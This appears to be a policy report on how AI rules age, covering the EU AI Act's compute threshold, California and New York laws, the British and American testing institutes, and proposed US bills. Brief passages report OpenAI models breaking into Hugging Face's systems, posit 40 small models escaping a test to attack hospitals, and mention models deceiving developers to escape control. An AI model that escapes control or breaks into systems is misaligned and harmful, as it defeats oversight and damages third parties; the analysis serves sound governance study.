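The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives a rough idea of how much time this could save. The bureau spent a year setting up, then took about 18 months after opening to issue its main mortgage rule, and lenders had another year to prepare. If the staff had already been in place, the bureau might have saved most of the setup year and some of the drafting time, perhaps one to two years out of three and a half. It would still have had to consult the public, publish the rule and give lenders time to comply.

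The saving might be larger for AI. The bureau could take experienced people from existing bank regulators, but few people know how to test the most advanced models, and AI companies pay them very well. Staff without powers may also be hard to keep, especially if companies ignore their findings.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is useful even though it cannot make rules. But it does have the legal power to take control of wreckage and demand documents. An AI testing body that relied on companies to volunteer their models and incident reports would learn only what they chose to share, so it probably needs a legal right to information from the start. The board also advises a regulator that can ground aircraft, while no US agency has a comparable general power over AI models.

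Bodies that only give advice can lose their funding easily. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The scientists who set American nutrition standards reviewed them about every five years until their core funding ended that same year. After that, they could do a review only when they found enough sponsors for it.

The biggest remaining task is for Congress to vote on binding powers. If Callander is right that an industry gains political influence as it grows, that vote will get harder to win each year. Congress could avoid a second vote by passing the powers at the start, with a sunrise clause that delays them until the agency has enough qualified staff. Opponents could then try to keep the agency too small to qualify. To prevent that, the law could set a date when the powers begin even if the agency isn't ready, though an unprepared agency might then have to enforce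 rules it doesn't fully understand.

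## How AI rules and testing bodies have aged since 2023

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. This suited software that does one job, but the model behind a chatbot can do thousands, and the company that trains it doesn't know which ones its customers will choose.

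The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, shows that Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The drafters had therefore corrected their first outdated assumption before the Act became law. The timing was lucky, because if they had finished in 2022, the correction would have needed an amendment.

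The chapter puts its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications.

WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks that a model has reached the threshold, but can contest the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as size, test scores and reach. It can change the threshold or add benchmarks to it by delegated act.

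The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily and the Commission can have rewritten without a vote in Parliament. Outside experts finished the code in July 2025, about two months late. Some of it doesn't depend on how AI works, such as a commitment that makes a company decide who oversees risk, who owns each risk, who monitors it and who provides assurance that the system works. That commitment should stay relevant as AI changes, but it is also vague. The European Commission's report on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), came out 15 months after the code.

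The Commission could not enforce the chapter until 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force and more than five years after it was proposed. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

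### What the EU has changed so far

The high-risk rules ran into trouble first. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August. They published the first standard only in October 2026. Without a change in the law, many companies would have had to obey the rules from 2 August 2026 without standards.

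The European Commission proposed a set of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text the following June. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline and just over eight months after the proposal. They postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

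The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that merely makes a product more convenient no longer risks being classed as high-risk. It softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The same amendment both removed and added requirements, so the rules did not change in only one direction.

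| Assumption | First clear sign of trouble | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about uses cover the main risks | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Chapter on general-purpose models, in force August 2024 | 20 months |
| Standards will be ready before the high-risk rules apply | Missed deadline, April 2025 | Rules postponed, July 2026 | 15 months |
| The list of banned uses is complete | Scandal over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, January 2026 | New ban, July 2026 | 6 months |
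| Training compute identifies the most capable models | OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, September 2024 | Line unchanged in September 2026 | 24 months so far |

These revisions were quick compared with the eight years the EU needed to adopt new rules for gene-edited plants. But the amendments mostly changed dates, and the approaching deadline gave companies and governments a shared reason to hurry. Only the new ban responded to something people had started doing with AI. The duties on general-purpose models did not move, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*.

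It is also too early to look for the lock-in Pierson describes. The Commission has been able to enforce the chapter on models for only four months, so few companies have had time to build much around the 10^25 threshold. Three years of AI rules can show how quickly an assumption fails, but not whether the rule based on it will last until 2050.

### Why legislators chose training compute

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most capable models can set a threshold based on training compute. Models trained with more compute generally do better on tests, as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes, and developers can estimate the amount before training starts. Large training runs also cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so a compute threshold spares universities and most start-ups.

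Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of a word) it is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold.

The line also looked more stable in 2023 than it does now. GPT-4, which took the lead on Epoch AI's index of general ability in March 2023, scores 126. Claude 3 Opus, the next model to lead, took over in February 2024 and scores less than one point more. European negotiators agreed on the line between those dates. By June 2026 the leader, Claude Fable 5, had reached 162.

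Training methods have become more efficient, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that this would weaken the link between any fixed compute threshold and risk, though gradually.

Inference compute weakened the link between training compute and capability faster. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that once required 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference with compute used when it answers. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found large recent gains from inference and from refinement after the main training run, especially in mathematics, software and science.

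A developer can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one. This gives the small model much of the large model's ability without repeating the original training run.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring training and inference compute together, as a weighted sum of their logarithms. This would rank models better, but it would be awkward in a law. The developer sets the training compute once, but customers may choose how much inference compute the model uses on each question, so the same model could be above the legal threshold for one customer and below it for another.

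### Two models on the wrong sides

Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is clearly above the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for o4-mini, released in April 2025, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably below the threshold because the model is small. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1 answered about 51% correctly and o4-mini about 81%. The Act therefore presumes that the weaker model poses systemic risk but probably doesn't presume this of the stronger one.

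Whether a model can be recalled matters as well as its test scores. Anyone can download Llama, so Meta can't recall it if somebody discovers a dangerous use. It also isn't obvious what counts as training. If o4-mini learned from a bigger model's answers, a regulator could reasonably count the compute that produced those answers toward o4-mini's training total.

The Act has a remedy for each mistake. Meta could contest the presumption, and the Commission could designate o4-mini. But a model wrongly below the line is harder to notice. A company has good reason to speak up when its model is wrongly above the line, but it may prefer to keep quiet when the model is wrongly below, so the Commission has to find the problem itself.

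### How many models are over the lines

Only a handful of models had passed 10^25 operations when negotiators chose that threshold. Epoch AI's list, whose newest models date from mid-2025, has 33 that have passed it and 22 more that may have. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have a numerical estimate above 10^26, the threshold in American rules, but the list gives no figure for several other large models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would pass 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

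*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. That would be roughly three to nine models for each of the 36 people in the Commission's evaluation unit. Many will be old by then, though, and some will never be released in Europe.

The counts are rough because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI's estimates of it from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the compute companies report.

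Some industry lobbyists want the Commission to raise the compute threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations, which would keep the list of models short. That makes sense if the aim is to concentrate on the few most advanced models. But if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold should probably fall over time, because training a model with that ability takes less and less compute. Because one threshold can't serve both aims, the Commission's power to move it is less useful than it sounds, and its power to add benchmarks matters more.

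In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that the threshold be reviewed regularly and that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, rather than afterwards.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these problems but say the threshold is only a first filter. Regulators can use it to identify, with little effort, which models to examine, and then use tests to decide how to treat them. Ansari agrees but stresses that the filter gives regulators no information about what happens after training. The defence works well against the complaint that thresholds catch too many models, since regulators can clear the harmless ones after testing. It doesn't help with models the filter misses, because nobody is obliged to test them. The approach also requires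 a regulator with enough staff to do the testing.

### The American lines

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. It let the Commerce Secretary redefine the threshold as the technology changed, making it one of the most flexible early AI rules. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a month before the release of Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates crossed the threshold. The rule ended before it could go out of date, which fits Lewis's finding that what a president creates by order is easier to end.

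California's legislature passed an AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and a state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. OpenAI had released a preview of its o1 model 17 days earlier.

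Leicht thinks that if SB 1047 had become law, the most advanced systems would soon have been hard to classify under it. Dickinson and Frazier complain that the bill's threshold would have covered far more models than its drafters intended. The example of Llama and o4-mini suggests that both criticisms could easily be right.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but also counts the compute used for any later refinement of the model. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This limits the damage if the threshold proves too low, because a small company that crosses it has far fewer duties. The revenue test also means the law partly regulates companies instead of models, one of the options Leicht was unsure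 about.

SB 53 is harder to revise than SB 1047 would have been. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Needing a new law may not be a serious obstacle in California, where the legislature meets every year and one party has a large majority, but it would be a much bigger obstacle in Congress.

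New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26. The version that legislators passed in June also covered a model distilled from a more powerful one if the computing cost more than $5 million. Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law.

### Testing bodies without a statute

Britain and the United States began by hiring staff to test AI and mostly left binding rules for later. The British government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, within its standards agency, NIST. Neither institute had statutory duties or any power to make companies hand over a model, so both depended on companies to cooperate.

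By the end of 2024, about a year after they were founded, the two institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The Commission had to wait until August 2026 for its power to demand access. The institutes were quicker largely because they did not need a new law before they could start.

The mandates of testing bodies have also changed quickly. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The same government had been in office since the previous summer.

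In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its work on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, but it also had to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the centre to check Chinese models for the Communist Party's views. In September the centre published an evaluation that found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

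Neither body's mandate stayed fixed, and both governments kept most of the technical testing that matters for severe risks. But ministers could change the institutes' goals with a press release, and a government that lost interest in these risks could end the testing just as easily. The changes may also make outsiders less willing to believe the results. If an administration that wants American companies to win asks its own testers to examine a Chinese rival, many people will doubt an unfavourable report even if its measurements are correct.

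The powers of the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, are set by statute, so a new commissioner can't simply give it a different purpose. However, the office is short of staff. The 2026 amendments state that the Commission should give it enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but they leave staffing levels to the ordinary budget.

### Models that never leave the company

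In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found that a research model used only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Most early AI rules borrowed product law's common assumption that the danger starts when a company releases something.

A model can be more dangerous when used inside the company that developed it than when released to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use versions that comply with any request, because they trust their own employees. Companies may also let these models change experimental code or start training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do. Outsiders see none of this unless the company reports it.

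It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers models that companies use only internally. A company that uses its own AI system can count as putting it into service, which brings the system under the Act. Kwon and Casper think the main exception is narrow, because it covers only systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, but treats the research exception as a complicated objection to those readings.

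Two other provisions make the question harder. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Another provision exempts testing before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. Suppose a company tests a model in what it believes is a closed environment, and the model gets out and attacks a real business. Lawyers could argue that the test was exempt because the company planned it as a closed one, or that it was not exempt because the harm happened in the real world.

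The American state laws are better written on this point because they explicitly mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper still find large gaps in what regulators would learn.

| | Internal use | What the regulator gets | Reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably covered, with exceptions for research | A general safety framework, with a detailed report only when the model goes on the market | Applies throughout the model's life |
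| California, SB 53 | Explicitly covered | Summaries of the risks every three months | Within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Explicitly covered | Summaries every three months, and a register of developers | Within 72 hours |

Neither state receives the test data behind the summaries or can check the summaries independently. Of the two laws, only California's protects employees who report dangers.

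California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Most of it requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape control can also count. But if a model broke into another company's computers and injured nobody, its developer might have nothing to report. The law covers the right models but misses near misses like this, which would help a regulator see which risks to worry about.

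Unlike a product, an internal model has no release date to prompt an assessment, and a company can change it every week. The EU code requires a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, but lets the developer decide what "materially" means. By the time the regulator reads an annual or quarterly report, the company may have replaced the model it describes. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at the plants who can see monitoring data as it comes in.

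## What proposed AI regulators would fix in place

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that three members of the US House released on 2 December 2026, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts inspectors in nuclear plants. The evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two other proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

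The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three, was introduced in July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a revised version in November, which Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that the revision adds a catastrophic risk category for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

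| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations (July text) | Advanced AI models | Frontier models, including those used only internally |
| Main method | Published safety plans, checked by licensed private organisations | Approval before release, with private organisations verifying models | Government testing, safety standards and liability |
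| What the regulator decides | Minimum contents of safety plans, who may check them, whether to raise the thresholds | Whether a model may go on the market | Safety standards, limits on growth in capability, levels of human oversight |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce their bills again in the next one.

### What the FRONTIER Act's July text would fix

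The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, is flexible in some respects and rigid in others. A developer counts as "large" if over the past three years it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as "very large" above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Both tiers include affiliated companies, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the thresholds by splitting up. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. Licensed private organisations would also assess the very large ones.

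A new under secretary would set the minimum contents of the safety plans within 180 days and review them at least once a year. The 180-day deadline is ambitious because the bill requires notice-and-comment procedure, which typically takes more than a year.

The bill guards against outdated tests. An organisation applying for a licence must explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and the under secretary must revoke the licence if they find that new technology has made those methods obsolete. The NRC's founders gave it no comparable duty to abandon its assumptions about light-water reactors.

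The compute threshold is much less flexible. The under secretary would decide at least every two years whether to raise it, but could never lower it. The under secretary would have to consider better algorithms, although these are usually a reason to lower the threshold. The regulator could release models from the rules, but only Congress could add smaller ones, which is the reverse of the nuclear ratchet. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small developers that the law would never expand to cover them.

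The bill also fixes the goal. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike the NRC's old mandate, this counts benefits as well as risks, but the result depends on probabilities that nobody knows how to measure well. Suppose a model would save 100 lives and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 20,000 people. The expected deaths are 20, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected deaths are 200 and it fails. A developer and a regulator could easily disagree by a factor of ten about that chance.

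### The department, the testers and the start date

Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department would let it start work sooner, because the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models. But the department also promotes American business, and a similar conflict between promoting and regulating an industry led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission. A regulator is also hard to move once congressional committees have an interest in where it sits, as the CFTC's history shows.

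The bills differ more on who does the testing. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act's approach. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that "freezing" perfect rules in place won't work, and he wants competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competition could well produce better tests, but it would also create an industry with a reason to defend private testing even if government testing later looked better.

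The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related doubt about a plan that OpenAI published in June. The paper suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a network of private assessors built from scratch, because there are only about five leading developers. It also warns that a requirement to test models before release will be effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with them. A lack of capacity would be a serious problem under the SAFE AI Act, because the government would do the testing itself.

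Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it became law, or at the end of 2028 if the president signed it in mid-2027. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted by Hashim and colleagues, sees about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If that happened, most of the rules would take effect too late. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, which would give the public some protection while the regulator writes its rules.

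### Forty small models

A hypothetical case shows how the three proposals might work after a change their drafters did not have in mind. Suppose several companies train 40 small models, using 3 × 10^25 operations for each. None can do much damage alone. A security firm connects them to look for flaws in its clients' software. Some models search, others write code, and the rest check the results. Together they turn out to be extremely good at this, and they escape the test and break into hospital computer systems. Training all 40 models took 1.2 × 10^27 operations, 12 times the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but each model is well below it.

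Under the July text, the regulator would probably need Congress to act. The threshold applies to each model separately and counts only that model's training and later modification. The security firm has trained nothing, so it isn't a developer. The regulator couldn't lower the threshold to reach the small models, and if it argued that the group was one big model, a judge would not have to defer to it.

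The regulator could act if one model above the threshold was directing the others. The bill does not exclude harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software when the frontier model materially contributed to that harm. The regulator could also write a rule requiring large developers to plan for their models working in groups, but this would not address groups made up only of small models.

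The definition of catastrophic risk could be hard to apply even then. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from "a single incident". If a group of AI agents stole $20,000 from each of 60,000 people over several months, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but lawyers could argue about whether this was one incident or 60,000.

The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, but this danger appeared afterwards, when a customer connected the models. For models that needed a licence, the regulator could perhaps add a condition limiting their use in large groups. For the rest, a new rule could cover the group if the law lets the regulator define an advanced model by what a system can do. If the law instead fixes a number for training compute, Congress would have to act.

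The SAFE AI Act seems better suited to the problem, because evaluators inside the companies could test models in groups and CAISI could add such a test to its safety standards by rule. But the Act has the same difficulty with small models if its final text defines frontier models by their individual size. Its liability rule could help even if the regulator did nothing, since it would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The hospitals would still need to show which of the 40 models did the damage, or persuade a court to hold several developers jointly responsible.

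### Broad powers and the courts

Rep. Sara Jacobs promises that the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft does this by giving CAISI unusually broad powers. CAISI could require a company to obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models, and to have "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

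A company challenging such a ban could argue that a power to require human oversight does not include a power to outlaw a whole way of doing research, and that because this is a major question, Congress should have granted the power explicitly. That argument would be weaker against a limit on growth, because the draft mentions those limits directly. Against a growth limit, the company would more likely object that Congress had delegated its lawmaking power without explaining what rate of growth is too fast.

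Courts have accepted very broad instructions before, including the Clean Air Act's "adequate margin of safety". The sponsors could still make the grant of authority easier to defend in court by stating a purpose for the limits, such as keeping capabilities from growing faster than evaluators can test them. The FRONTIER Act is less exposed to this kind of lawsuit, but mainly because its regulator could do less.

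A company would probably sue over an emergency order, and a judge could suspend the order within days. The regulator would have to explain the danger to the judge quickly, so it would need to have staff and test results before the emergency began.

### Limits measured by perplexity

To limit the growth of capabilities, a regulator first has to measure them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested using perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They made the suggestion on 30 November 2026 in a call for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues report. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing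 each limit.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gave the three words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by that number, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

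This measure has an advantage over training compute because it shows what the training achieved, not how much calculation went into it. It also doesn't require anyone to write new exam questions. But models split text into pieces of different sizes, so a regulator would have to convert the scores to a common unit and test every model on the same text.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task, such as writing a working program.

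A developer could easily game a limit based on perplexity. Suppose a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2. Its developer could make it report 1/4 instead and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other words. The perplexity would double from 2 to 4, but the correct word would still be the most likely one, so a model that always chose the most likely word would give the same answers as before. Inspectors with access to the model could probably catch this. They would find it harder to deal with the shift towards reinforcement learning, which needn't involve cheating. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

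If CAISI adopted perplexity as its measure, the first limits might work well. Companies would then put more effort into training that perplexity doesn't measure. The 40 small models would also pass easily, since connecting them does not change how well each one predicts text. After a few years, the regulator would have a long series of perplexity scores and a staff trained to produce them. Some companies would have designed their training around the limit and would have good reason to oppose a new measure. The regulator could replace perplexity if it had chosen the measure by rule, but it would need a new law if Congress had put the measure in the statute.

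Altman and Brockman could reply that they proposed limits that evolve, and that companies can change an agreement faster than Congress can change a law. That's true as long as the companies agree, but they might not, because a new measure would put some of them closer to the limit than others. Kaplan raised his objections within a week, when the measure was still very easy to change because no one had built much around perplexity.

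### A global framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A year is very short for a treaty. The Kyoto Protocol came into force more than seven years after governments adopted it. Governments could more easily meet the deadline with a declaration, which would also be easy to revise, but it would not bind them.

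The hardest parts of an AI treaty to change would probably be what it covers, who sits on the oversight body and how members vote. Under a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol, governments could change a compute threshold quickly, but covering groups of small models might take a full amendment. A treaty that covered systems according to the harm it was meant to prevent would avoid some of this difficulty, but governments would then have to agree on when a system was dangerous enough to be covered.

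### Why supporters want some things fixed

Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies are promising but that only legislation can make every company accept them. He points to social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. A firm rule is also easier to enforce. If a statute requires companies to report incidents within three days, a judge can see whether a company complied, whereas a company can argue about what "timely" means. Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, likewise says the bill would give companies clear rules.

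Supporters also have reason to fear a later government that wants a weaker regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary who writes the rules. That under secretary could use the yearly review to improve the requirements for safety plans or to cut them back to the statutory minimum. The British and American testing institutes and the EPA's climate programme all changed course without a legislative vote. Duties written into law would survive such a change on paper, but a hostile government could still decline to enforce them. Declining would be harder if the statute let outsiders sue over missed deadlines, as the Clean Air Act does.

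But legislators can also make a weak rule hard to change. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) warned that the bill could forestall stronger regulation later, at a time of unusual political interest in passing something better. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold raises a similar but smaller concern. It protects small developers from a stricter future regulator, just as a statutory reporting duty protects the public from a laxer one. As Moe's theory predicts, what becomes permanent depends on who has the votes when Congress writes the law.

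Another protection is to leave stronger state laws in force, which doesn't require Congress to predict which rules will last. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. All three current proposals would let states go further. California may soon do so. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended in November that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January.
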